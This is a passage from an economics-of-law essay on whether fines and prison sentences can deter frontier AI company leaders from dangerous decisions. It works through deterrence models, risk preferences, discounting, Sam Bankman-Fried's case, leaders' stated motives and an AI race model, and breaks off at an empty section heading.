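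In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) argues that fines can deter only up to the limit of what an offender can pay. He gives the example of a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8 per cent, cancelling the expected gain takes a fine of $12.5 million, more than the company has. Coffee called this the "deterrence trap". He thought individuals were different, because the law can still threaten them with prison when the fine needed would exceed their wealth.

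A founder can fall into the same trap. If his marginal gain is $10 billion and the chance of conviction is 8 per cent, deterring him would take a fine of $125 billion, more than six times a $20 billion fortune. Coffee was right that prison can deter more than a fine can, but it would deter a risk-neutral founder in this position only if he found it worse than losing everything he owns.

Coffee also pointed out that a conviction damages a white-collar defendant's reputation, and cited research on draft evaders which suggested that stigma is the main deterrent for middle-class offenders. This is a good argument for criminal penalties over civil ones, but less clearly for prison over fines, since a founder convicted and fined $18 billion would also be disgraced. Dau-Schmidt reports that judges nevertheless see prison as a punishment of "special abhorrence" to white-collar offenders and reserve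 fines for less serious cases. He quotes a federal judge who considered one jail sentence worth 100 consent decrees (court-approved settlements). The judge thought fines were meaningless because the defendant always recovers the money, either from the proceeds of the crime or from the company.

Posner's further idea, that fining the corporation would usually be enough, works badly for AI companies. He reasoned that the corporation could then sack the guilty manager or cut his pay, but Musk and Zuckerberg control most of the votes in their companies, so it is hard to see who would sack them.

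Before a disaster, Posner is right that a large enough fine could weigh as heavily as prison on someone worth $20 billion, but he is much less likely to be right after one. A fine also leaves the offender free to earn money again. Investors might well give a bankrupt but famous AI founder several billion dollars to start another company, which he could not accept if he were in prison.

### Longer sentences or likelier ones

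The Sanders–Casar proposal would allow up to 20 years in prison. Whether 20 years deters much more than 5 depends on how the harm to the prisoner grows with the length of the sentence. Polinsky and Shavell analysed three possibilities in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (1999).

- **In proportion:** each year is as bad as the one before, so 20 years is four times as bad as 5.
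- **Faster:** later years are worse than earlier ones, perhaps because separation from family becomes more and more painful.
- **More slowly:** the first year is the worst. Prisoners may get used to prison, and much of the stigma comes from having been there at all.

In their model, the strength of the threat is the expected disutility, p × D, where p is the probability of prison and D is the disutility of the sentence. They start with a 50 per cent chance of a 10-year sentence and compare lengthening the sentence by 20 per cent, to 12 years, with raising the probability by 20 per cent, to 60 per cent.

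| How disutility grows | Example | Expected disutility at the start | With a longer sentence | With a likelier sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 3 for each year | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Faster | Number of years squared | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| More slowly | 200 for the first year, 10 for each later year | 145 | 155 | 174 |

The units are arbitrary, so numbers can be compared only within a row. If disutility grows in proportion to sentence length, the two changes deter equally. The longer sentence deters more if disutility grows faster than that, and the likelier sentence deters more if it grows more slowly.

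Polinsky and Shavell describe people in the last group as "risk preferring in imprisonment", because they would rather have an even chance of 8 or 12 years than 10 years for certain. This is separate from their attitude to risking money, so a founder might refuse to bet his fortune on a coin toss and still prefer an uncertain sentence to a fixed one.

They think white-collar offenders probably belong in this group, because any time in prison is very hard on them, while the stigma and lost earning power depend little on the length of the sentence. Lost earnings hardly matter to someone with $20 billion, but he would also lose control of his company. That loss also depends little on the length of the sentence, because the board must replace him as soon as he goes to prison. With the numbers in the last row of the table, 5 years would have a disutility of 240 and 20 years a disutility of 390,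 only about 1.6 times as much.

A very long sentence might not fit this pattern. A leader who is 60 may come home after 5 years but die in prison if the term is 20. The later years could then weigh more on him than the earlier ones, at least once he seriously considers that possibility.

The three patterns also affect how cheaply a government can deter crime. Suppose offenders face a 30 per cent chance of a 4-year sentence, and the government raises the sentence to 5 years. If disutility grows in proportion to the sentence, the government can spend less on investigations and let the probability fall to 24 per cent without weakening the threat. If disutility is the square of the number of years, the probability can fall to 19.2 per cent. But if the first year is by far the worst, as in the last row of the table, the probability can fall only to 28.75 per cent, and the average offender spends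 more time in prison than before. Polinsky and Shavell therefore suggest that shorter but likelier sentences may be best for white-collar crime.

Prison costs are trivial when the law targets only a few dozen people. For frontier AI leaders, the stronger reason to prefer a higher chance of prison is that it may deter more.

### How discounting weakens the later years

Many people care less about something bad the further in the future it is, which economists describe with a discount rate. At a rate of 10 per cent a year, a year in prison that starts one year from now feels about 9 per cent less bad than one that starts today. The later years of a long sentence therefore deter less than the earlier ones, even if every year is equally unpleasant when it comes.

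If each year has a disutility of c and the discount rate is r, a sentence of s years has a total disutility today of

d(s) = c + c/(1 + r) + c/(1 + r)² + … + c/(1 + r)^(s − 1)

With c equal to 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the totals are

- **5 years:** 4.17
- **20 years:** 9.36

A sentence four times as long is therefore only about 2.2 times as bad. A 10 per cent chance of 20 years deters about as much as a 22 per cent chance of 5 years. If investigators could raise the chance of conviction by that much, Congress could cut the maximum sentence from 20 years to 5 without losing deterrence.

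Discounting also reduces the weight of the whole sentence if it starts late. Trials and appeals for a wealthy defendant can take years. At a 10 per cent annual discount rate, a sentence that starts four years after his decision weighs about a third less than one that starts immediately. But the gain may also arrive late, because founders often have to wait before selling their shares.

Giovanni Mastrobuoni and David Rivers estimated how impatient offenders are by studying a mass pardon in Italy in 2006, which released prisoners with up to three years left to serve. Anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with similar records could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on how much of their old sentence remained. Mastrobuoni and Rivers compared reoffending rates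 among people with different amounts of time remaining, and estimated that offenders gave each year in prison, on average, only 74 per cent as much weight as the year before it.

In *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation*, Polinsky and Riskind (2017) express this as a discount rate of about 30 per cent. With the Italian estimate, the total disutility of prison is 2.99 for 5 years and 3.84 for 20 years, so the 15 extra years make the sentence only 28 per cent worse. They also cite a Swedish study by Åkerlund and colleagues, who found that people with discount rates of 58 per cent or more were significantly more likely to commit crimes.

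AI founders are probably much more patient than the people in the Italian sample. Those people had already gone to prison, so the threat of it had failed to deter them at least once. Building a company rewards people who can wait. Brockman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and still cannot sell his shares on a public market. Polinsky and Riskind report that studies of the discount rates governments use generally find values between 3.5 and 7 per cent. A founder with a rate of 5 per cent would regard 20 years in prison as about 2.9 times as bad as 5 years, so the longer sentence would still be a much heavier threat.

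### What people pay to stay out of jail

Discount rates compare one year in prison with another, but they don't measure how bad prison is compared with losing money. David Abrams and Chris Rohlfs estimated this using a bail experiment in Philadelphia in the early 1980s. Researchers randomly chose some judges to follow new bail guidelines while others continued as before, so similar defendants had to put up different amounts of money to go free until trial. From how many paid each amount, Abrams and Rohlfs estimated that the typical defendant would pay about $1,000 for 90 days of freedom.

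At the same price per day, avoiding 20 years in prison would cost about $81,000. Nobody would expect a billionaire to choose prison over paying that. The estimate is so low largely because the defendants had little money, and many would have struggled to raise $1,000 however much they hated jail. They were also paying for a few months at home before trial, not to avoid a conviction and a long sentence.

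Scaling the estimate by wealth instead implies that a founder with a $20 billion fortune would pay $10 billion to avoid 90 days in jail, which is hard to believe. This assumes a defendant with $2,000 in savings, for whom $1,000 was half of everything he owned. The two methods' results differ by a factor of ten million, so the Philadelphia result is almost no help in estimating how much a billionaire would pay to avoid jail.

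Nobody has run a comparable experiment on billionaires, and founders may not know how bad prison would be for them. Polinsky and Shavell note that people could easily misjudge this because prison is so different from ordinary life. Deterrence depends on how bad a leader expects prison to be, and a founder who has never been in prison may be more afraid of it than someone who has served time.

### Break-even probabilities with log utility

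Without a reliable measurement, the best approach is to try several values. Suppose again that a founder has $20 billion and would give up 90 per cent of it to avoid a long sentence that he would otherwise certainly serve. He is then indifferent between going to prison with his fortune intact and staying free with $2 billion. With log utility, the disutility of the sentence is

D = ln(20) − ln(2) = ln(10) = 2.30

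Now suppose that a dangerous decision would increase his fortune by 5 per cent, or $1 billion, which is the marginal gain from avoiding a six-month delay in the earlier example. Its utility is

U = ln(21) − ln(20) = 0.049

If conviction takes away the gain but leaves the original $20 billion, the break-even probability is

p* = U / (U + D) = 0.049 / (0.049 + 2.30) = 2.1 per cent

So he refrains if he thinks his chance of going to prison is above about one in fifty. The table shows the same calculation for larger gains and for founders who fear prison less or more.

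| Share of wealth he would give up to avoid the sentence | D | Fortune grows by 5% (gain of $1 billion) | Fortune doubles (gain of $20 billion) | Fortune grows tenfold (gain of $180 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 6.6% | 50% | 77% |
| 90% | 2.30 | 2.1% | 23% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.7% | 9% | 25% |

In the middle row, the founder's gain of $180 billion is ten times what he would pay to avoid prison, yet a 50 per cent chance of prison is enough to cancel it. The gain would multiply his wealth by ten, and he considers prison as bad as dividing his wealth by ten, which under log utility is an equally large change.

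For a 20-year sentence, a founder in the top row would rather serve the time than live on $10 billion, and it is hard to imagine anyone with that preference. A founder in the bottom row would rather live on $20 million than serve the 20 years. That seems a fairly ordinary preference, so 90 per cent may be a cautious assumption for a sentence of that length.

A shorter prison term may weigh much less on a very rich founder. If he would give up 90 per cent of his wealth to avoid 20 years in prison and has a discount rate of 10 per cent, 5 years has a disutility of 1.03 in log wealth, equivalent to losing 64 per cent of his wealth. The probability of prison at which doubling his fortune stops being worth the risk rises from 23 per cent for a 20-year term to 40 per cent for a 5-year term. The rise would be smaller if the first year in prison were much worse than later ones.

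The figures in the table also depend on the founder losing the gain when he is convicted. If he keeps it, the break-even probability becomes U / D, which makes the most difference when the gain is large. In the middle row, the probability barely changes for a gain of 5 per cent, but it rises from 23 to 30 per cent for a doubling and from 50 to 100 per cent for a tenfold gain. In the top row, even certain prison would not deter him from a tenfold gain.

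A bounded penalty can outweigh a gain of billions for these founders because each extra billion matters less to them than the last. This result depends mostly on that assumption. A risk-neutral founder who would also pay $18 billion to avoid the sentence has a break-even probability of 91 per cent for the $180 billion gain, rather than 50 per cent.

Log utility is plausible for money that people spend on themselves, since someone with $40 billion can buy little that someone with $20 billion can't. It is less plausible for money they intend to give away, as the Anthropic founders do with most of their shares. If a founder wants to pay for vaccines, the second $10 billion may save nearly as many lives as the first, so he could be harder to deter than a founder who only wants to be rich.

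## Leaders who accept or seek risk

Log utility makes prison a strong threat, but some founders may value every billion equally or enjoy a gamble for its own sake. Economists have long suspected that people who commit crimes also accept or seek risk. This suspicion goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria's claim that the certainty of punishment prevents more crime than its severity.

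### Becker's argument that offenders like risk

In Becker's model (*Crime and Punishment*, 1974, a reprint of his 1968 article), only risk-seeking people respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size. If Beccaria's claim is right, the model implies that offenders are risk-seeking.

Suppose an offence leaves a woman with $100,000 if nobody catches her, and she faces a 25 per cent chance of a $40,000 fine. Doubling either the probability or the fine would raise the average fine from $10,000 to $20,000. The table shows the guaranteed sum she would value as much as committing the offence, so a lower figure means stronger deterrence.

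| Attitude to risk | At the start (25% chance of $40,000) | Probability doubled (50% chance of $40,000) | Fine doubled (25% chance of $80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (log utility) | $88,000 | $77,500 | $66,900 |
| Risk-neutral | $90,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Risk-seeking (wealth squared) | $91,700 | $82,500 | $87,200 |

Doubling the fine makes the worst outcome much worse but leaves it fairly unlikely. A risk-averse person strongly dislikes that combination, while a risk-seeking person prefers it to a smaller but more likely fine.

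The general proof compares two ways of valuing a dollar. If Y is the offender's wealth including the gain, f is the fine and U′ is the extra utility from one more dollar, probability matters more than severity when

[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)

The left side is the average utility of the dollars that the fine takes. The right side is the utility of one more dollar to someone who has paid the fine. The left side can be larger only if dollars become more valuable to a person as they get richer, which makes that person risk-seeking. *Certainty, severity, and their relative deterrent effects* notes that severity matters more than certainty for risk-averse offenders.

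Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that the probability of punishment had a larger effect on crime than its severity. Becker concluded that offenders sought risk, at least over the range of punishments then in use. If he was right, the leaders most likely to break an AI safety law might also be the least deterred by a long sentence that few people serve.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

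Becker's model assumes that offenders keep the gain even after conviction. Klick and Mungan (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts and Implied Risk Preferences*, showed that his conclusion no longer follows if convicted offenders lose some of the gain. A higher probability of punishment then raises both the expected penalty and the expected loss of the gain, while a larger penalty raises only the expected penalty.

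Suppose a risk-neutral man can gain $30,000 from a fraud, with a 25 per cent chance of losing the gain and paying a $20,000 fine. On average he makes $17,500. Doubling the fine reduces that to $12,500, but doubling the probability reduces it to $5,000. He therefore responds more to the probability than to the size of the fine, even though he does not seek risk. Someone slightly risk-averse would do the same.

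The deterrence condition for AI leaders, p × D > (1 − p) × U, has the same property. Doubling D raises only the left side, while doubling p also lowers the right side. Klick and Mungan add that prison delays the enjoyment of the gain even when no court takes it away. Police can also prevent the gain by interrupting a crime, and an inspector would prevent an AI company's gain by stopping a dangerous training run before it finished.

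*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) describes a similar effect when courts impose fines and prison together. If the government lengthens the sentence and lowers the probability of punishment so that the average time in prison stays the same, the average fine falls and the threat weakens.

Impatience can also make offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Offenders who discount the later years of a sentence will care less about a longer one, as the Italian estimates suggested. Mungan and Klick (2015), in *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences*, found that discounting future gains can by itself produce this response even in risk-averse offenders, including those for whom prison gets no easier with time.

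Neilson and Winter (1997), in *On criminals' risk attitudes*, showed that risk-averse people can be more sensitive to the certainty of punishment than to its severity if they don't simply weight each outcome's utility by its probability. For example, a conviction may change how much someone enjoys money, whatever the sentence, or people may give extra weight to the worst possible outcome.

Mungan and Klick (2016), in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, add that stigma or being judgment-proof could make offenders care little about a heavier penalty.

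According to *Coddling Fatalistic Criminals* (1997), risk-neutral people who have a long series of chances to commit crimes will seem to love risk. A higher probability of detection can even make them commit more crimes, probably because someone who expects to end up in prison anyway has little left to lose. An AI leader who had already broken the law in several releases might think the same way about the next one.

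Experiments have not settled the matter. Michael Block and Vernon Gerety (1995) gave students and prisoners chances to break rules for money at the risk of a fine. The prisoners responded more to the probability of the fine and the students more to its size, which is what Becker would predict if only the prisoners liked risk. But Lana Friesen (2012) found in another laboratory experiment that severity deterred more than probability. Klick and Mungan think that the experiments on the whole support Beccaria's claim about criminals, but that existing evidence cannot distinguish risk-seeking from their own explanation.

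Convicted burglars are a poor guide to how AI company leaders would behave. Becker's result is more useful as a warning that bold leaders would respond differently to the same law than cautious ones.

### Break-even probabilities for bolder founders

Consider again a founder with $20 billion who would give up 90 per cent of it to avoid a long sentence. If he is risk-neutral, his utility is simply his wealth in billions of dollars, so

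D = 20 − 2 = 18

A decision that would double his fortune has a utility of 20, so the break-even probability is 20 / (20 + 18), or 53 per cent.

If a risk-seeking founder's utility equals his wealth squared, then D = 20² − 2² = 396. Doubling his fortune adds 40² − 20² = 1,200 to his utility, so the break-even probability rises to 75 per cent. In both cases, conviction takes away the gain but leaves the original $20 billion.

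| Attitude to risk | Fortune grows by 5% (gain of $1 billion) | Fortune doubles (gain of $20 billion) | Fortune grows tenfold (gain of $180 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5.3% | 53% | 91% |
| Risk-seeking (wealth squared) | 9.4% | 75% | 99% |

With log utility, the corresponding figures were 2.1, 23 and 50 per cent. For a 5 per cent gain, the differences are small in absolute terms. Even the risk-seeking founder would not protect his company from delay if doing so carried a 10 per cent chance of prison. For a tenfold gain, prison would have to be almost certain to deter either of these men.

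A harsher sentence would barely change the risk-neutral founder's decision. If he would give up his entire fortune to avoid prison, rather than 90 per cent of it, D would rise from 18 to 20, but the break-even probability for the tenfold gain would fall only from 91 to 90 per cent. He can't give up more than his fortune to stay free, while his potential gain has no such limit. Log utility shrinks large gains and magnifies large losses. Without it, the $180 billion gain far outweighs the penalty.

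This measure may understate how much he dreads prison, because he can pay no more than he owns to avoid it but might refuse to serve 20 years for any sum. He could be risk-neutral about money and still have a D far above 20. But the break-even probability for the tenfold gain would fall to 50 per cent only if he considered prison as bad as losing $180 billion, nine times his fortune.

If the risk-neutral founder keeps the gain after conviction, even the certainty of prison would not deter him from doubling his fortune, because U is 20 and D is only 18.

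It is extreme to assume that a founder's utility equals his wealth squared. Such a founder would stake his entire $20 billion on a coin toss to gain another $8.3 billion. A risk-neutral founder would require a gain of slightly more than $20 billion to take the same bet. Very few people with that much money behave like either founder.

### How bold are founders and chief executives?

For *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives. They found that chief executives were significantly more risk-tolerant and more optimistic than the general public, and that the more risk-tolerant ones were more likely to buy other companies.

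The test of risk tolerance offered choices between a secure lifetime income and a gamble that might double it or cut it. Someone with log utility would risk up to half her income for an even chance of doubling it, while a risk-neutral person would risk nearly all of it. A chief executive can therefore be far bolder than average and still be closer to log utility than to risk neutrality.

Founders may differ from other people more narrowly, in being less averse to losses. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees in an experiment with 2,288 participants. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse, but when real money was at stake, they were no less risk-averse than the managers. They differed only in being less loss-averse, meaning that a loss bothered them less relative to a gain of the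 same size.

That could still weaken a threat of prison. If the risk-neutral founder in the table felt losses twice as strongly as gains, which is close to common estimates for ordinary people, giving up $18 billion would count as a loss of $36 billion. His break-even probability for doubling his fortune would then be 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent without loss aversion.

The entrepreneurs in the experiment mostly ran ordinary businesses. Founders of frontier AI companies took a path much less likely to lead to wealth, and the public hears mainly about those who succeeded. This selection favours people who tolerate risk, but also people who underestimated the odds against them.

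### Liking risk and underestimating it

An overconfident leader may make a dangerous decision without liking risk. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied overconfidence in chief executives who kept their stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in. These executives' jobs and wealth already depended on the company, so keeping the options suggested that they expected its shares to keep rising. On average, they did no better than if they had cashed in the options and bought an index fund.

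In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found that the odds of buying another company were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors also reacted worse to those purchases. A taste for risk could explain why someone keeps stock options, but other findings fit overconfidence better. These executives invested more when their companies had spare cash, as though they thought the market price was too low to justify selling new shares.

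The measure does not yet work for Anthropic's founders, who are not free to sell.

Overconfidence can also lead to crime. Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman (2012) examined 49 companies that American regulators had pursued for false accounts. In about three-quarters of them, the first misstatement looked more like excessive optimism than deliberate fraud. When the expected profits didn't come, executives had to lie to cover the gap. Something similar could happen at an AI company if a leader sincerely believes a model is safe, tells regulators so, and later has to choose between admitting the mistake and hiding it.

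In the deterrence condition, liking risk changes U and D. Overconfidence makes the leader's estimate of p too low and may also inflate the gain he expects. For a result offence, an overconfident leader underestimates both the chance of the disaster and the chance of conviction afterwards.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a leader who knowingly accepts the risk of prison from one who underestimates it. Suppose a decision would double a founder's fortune and the true chance of prison is 40 per cent. A risk-neutral founder who knows this goes ahead, because his break-even probability is 53 per cent. A founder with log utility should refuse if the chance is above 23 per cent, but he also goes ahead if he thinks it is only 20 per cent. Telling both founders the true figure would stop only the second. Publicity about investigations and convictions may therefore do a lot to deter overconfident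 leaders, while deterring those who knowingly accept the risk would require a higher chance of punishment or a smaller gain.

### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX is the best-known rich founder to have described himself as nearly risk-neutral. Forbes put his fortune at about $26 billion at its peak, and he said he planned to give almost all of it away.

In a Twitter thread in December 2020, Bankman-Fried discussed a bet with a 10 per cent chance of paying 10,000 times the amount staked. Someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000 if they had log utility, and all of it if they were completely risk-neutral. Bankman-Fried said he would stake more like $50,000, because his own utility was "closer to linear".

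Bankman-Fried went further in a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. He said, with some caveats, that he would, and he defended playing repeatedly. After ten rounds, the world's value would be about 22 per cent higher on average, but the chance that the world still existed would be only about 0.1 per cent.

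Caroline Ellison ran Sam Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research. She testified at his 2023 trial that he had told her in private he would be happy to flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good.

By then FTX had collapsed. The trial court found that its customers had lost more than $8 billion, its investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*. Bankman-Fried's deputies testified that he had told them to use customers' deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. A jury convicted him on all seven counts, which carried a combined maximum of 110 years in prison. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion.

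An appeals court upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The White House had already publicly turned down his requests. On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, including the "crushing fine" quoted in Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) reported that his petition argues FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, who have since received their money with interest. The appeals court had rejected that defence because fraud does not require an intention to cause a net loss. Unless he wins or receives a pardon, he is projected to be released in 2044, at about 52.

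Bankman-Fried's case shows that a founder worth billions may commit serious crimes despite the threat of decades in prison, but it is much weaker evidence that his attitude to risk was the cause. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*, Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but had bet badly on his chances of getting away with it. That describes someone who underestimated the chance of punishment (p), which a risk-averse person could also do.

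Desperation may also have played a part. In the summer of 2022 Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and refusing to use customers' deposits to repay them would probably have ruined both companies. By using the deposits, he stood to save almost his entire fortune.

Even a founder with log utility might have gambled then. Suppose honesty would have left him with $20 million and successful concealment with $20 billion, a thousand times as much. If he considered prison as bad as dividing his wealth by ten, his break-even probability would have been

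p* = ln(1,000) / (ln(1,000) + ln(10)) = 75 per cent

Desperation explains only part of his conduct, because he had also spent customers' money on property, political donations and investments. But his case suggests that AI leaders could become much harder to deter if their companies were about to fail, whatever their usual attitude to risk.

Famous cases may not be representative. Other founders may share Bankman-Fried's views about risk and still obey the law, but nobody has counted them. Ellison was a cooperating witness hoping for a lighter sentence, although Bankman-Fried's public statements support her testimony. His talk of linear utility may have been partly a way to justify risks he already wanted to take.

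### When the money is for good causes

Bankman-Fried's view depends on charities being able to use a second $10 billion almost as well as the first. If saving a life costs $5,000, each $10 billion saves two million people. A donor who values every life equally should therefore be risk-neutral about money.

A founder's gift is also only part of the money a cause receives. Suppose the good done grows with the logarithm of total spending, other donors give $200 billion, and the founder has $20 billion to give. He should accept a gamble that either doubles his gift or wipes it out if the chance of success is above 52 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent a risk-neutral person would need.

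The main objection is that philanthropy has diminishing returns too. Donors who choose well fund the best projects first, and some causes have few good projects or few people able to run them. If other donors provide only $1 billion in the previous example, the founder needs an 82 per cent chance of success to justify the gamble. He would then be the cause's main supporter, so losing his money would end most of its work, while doubling it would fund less valuable projects.

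Bankman-Fried was closer to this second position. His foundation quickly became one of the largest donors in small fields such as preventing pandemics and reducing risks from AI. When FTX failed, the grants stopped and some charities had to give money back. The scandal also damaged the reputation of the movement he supported, so the bad outcome was worse than never having had the money.

The Anthropic founders have a further reason for caution. All seven have pledged most of their shares, about $110 billion at the offer price, so their gifts will grow or shrink together. If the company does extremely well, each founder's donation will arrive alongside six other huge ones, and if it fails, their causes could lose all seven. Donors can limit diminishing returns by spending over several decades or moving to other causes, but $110 billion would do twice as much good as $55 billion only if the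 opportunities were very large and varied.

A plan to give money away can also make prison less of a threat than losing the money. If saving a life costs $5,000, a founder who gave up $18 billion to avoid prison would lose the chance to save 3.6 million people. A perfectly selfless founder would serve the sentence instead, so his D would be tiny in money terms. He would fear a court that could take the money much more than one that could only imprison him. Bankman-Fried's efforts to win a pardon suggest that he was not perfectly selfless.

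## Motives other than money: mission, rivalry and power

Besides money, AI leaders may want to do good, to keep the technology away from someone worse, or to hold power and be remembered for it. Sam Altman has almost no shares in OpenAI, so he would be easy to deter if he cared only about money.

Prison would end a leader's power, but it would not undo a cure that his company's AI had already found. The deterrence condition therefore needs two more terms:

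p × D > (1 − p) × (U + K) + G

- **K** is the value to the leader of the power and status that the dangerous decision brings, which he loses if he goes to prison.
- **G** is the value to him of the good he believes the decision does, which survives his conviction.

The break-even probability becomes

p* = (U + K + G) / (U + K + D)

A 2.1 per cent chance of prison cancels the $1 billion gain from releasing on time for the founder with $20 billion and log utility who would give up 90 per cent of his fortune to avoid prison. If he also believes the release will do good that he values as much as a 65 per cent increase in his fortune, G is 0.5 and his break-even probability rises to 23 per cent. If he valued the good as much as a tenfold increase in his fortune, G would equal D, and even certain prison would only just offset his total gain from the release.

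### Belief that AI will do great good

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A leader who thinks this way may judge a delay by how many people would die because of it. If AI would save a million lives a year, a six-month delay would mean half a million more deaths.

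As with money, though, only the marginal gain counts. If a rival would find the same cures a month later, holding back one company delays them by only a month. A disaster could also destroy the benefits or postpone them for decades, so a leader who expects enormous good from AI has a strong reason to avoid one. In his essay, Amodei argued for slowing down, saying that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. For a leader who agrees, a reckless release may have a negative G.

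### Belief that someone worse will build it

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of the founders' early emails. In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI began, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

Today the rival AI leaders fear is more often China. Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic has described a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies overtake American ones and the best models enable large-scale automated repression.

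Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Amodei, Musk and Altman have each defended their part in the race by suggesting that they would handle the technology more safely than their rivals, which cannot be true of all three. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now rejects the simplest version of this argument, that he should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says his strategy is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow. He concedes that the example works better when set by a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

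### Power and a place in history

In September 2026, an interviewer asked Altman whether he did his job for power. He replied that this "would be closer to true" than money, Dina reported. He added that he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

In September 2017 OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman, who were negotiating over who would run the company. He told Musk that "absolute control is extremely important to you", despite Musk's assurances to the contrary. He asked Altman whether AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can) was his primary motivation, and how it related to his political goals. Sutskever also noted Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an "AGI dictatorship", and warned against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator himself.

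A leader who wants power is easier to deter than one who is equally eager to do good, because prison takes the power away. If the 0.5 in the earlier example represents power instead of good, the break-even probability of prison falls from 23 to 19 per cent. The difference is greater when the motive is stronger. If K is 2.30, the break-even probability is 51 per cent for power and nearly 100 per cent for good. This assumes that the leader can still be convicted, but he might expect success to put him beyond the law.

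### How much leaders' own words can prove

The emails are useful because they were not written for the public. However, Sutskever was describing other people's motives in the middle of a dispute, and the two sides in a lawsuit publish the messages that help them. The emails are also about a decade old, and people who have since become billionaires may want different things now.

A more obvious problem with public essays is that the policies they propose may benefit the author's company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that his proposals would protect established companies by burdening newcomers. Neither point shows that he was insincere, since a policy can serve both the public and its author. Altman's remark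 about power is more convincing than most statements of noble purpose because it doesn't make him look good.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That suggests Amodei will give up some speed for safety, although he called the measure an experiment rather than a permanent commitment. The delay does not show how much speed he would give up if a rival were about to overtake him. No statement or action so far is precise enough to put a number on K or G.

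### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They assumed that

- each of n teams has a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ, so a larger μ makes skill more important than cutting corners
- each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety)
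- the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins
- the winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster
- a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

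s × e / μ = 1 / n, which means s = μ / (e × n)

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, using this result and the equivalent ones for teams that know more.

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
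| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is always safer when teams are less hostile to each other or when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's skill. A team that learns it has a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead, and a team that learns it is weak cuts them to have any chance of winning.

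That last result may not hold for a race in which companies repeatedly decide how fast to go. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied such a race between two firms and found that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A company that cannot see what its rival is doing has little reason to trust that the rival is slowing down too.

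### Adding prison to the race

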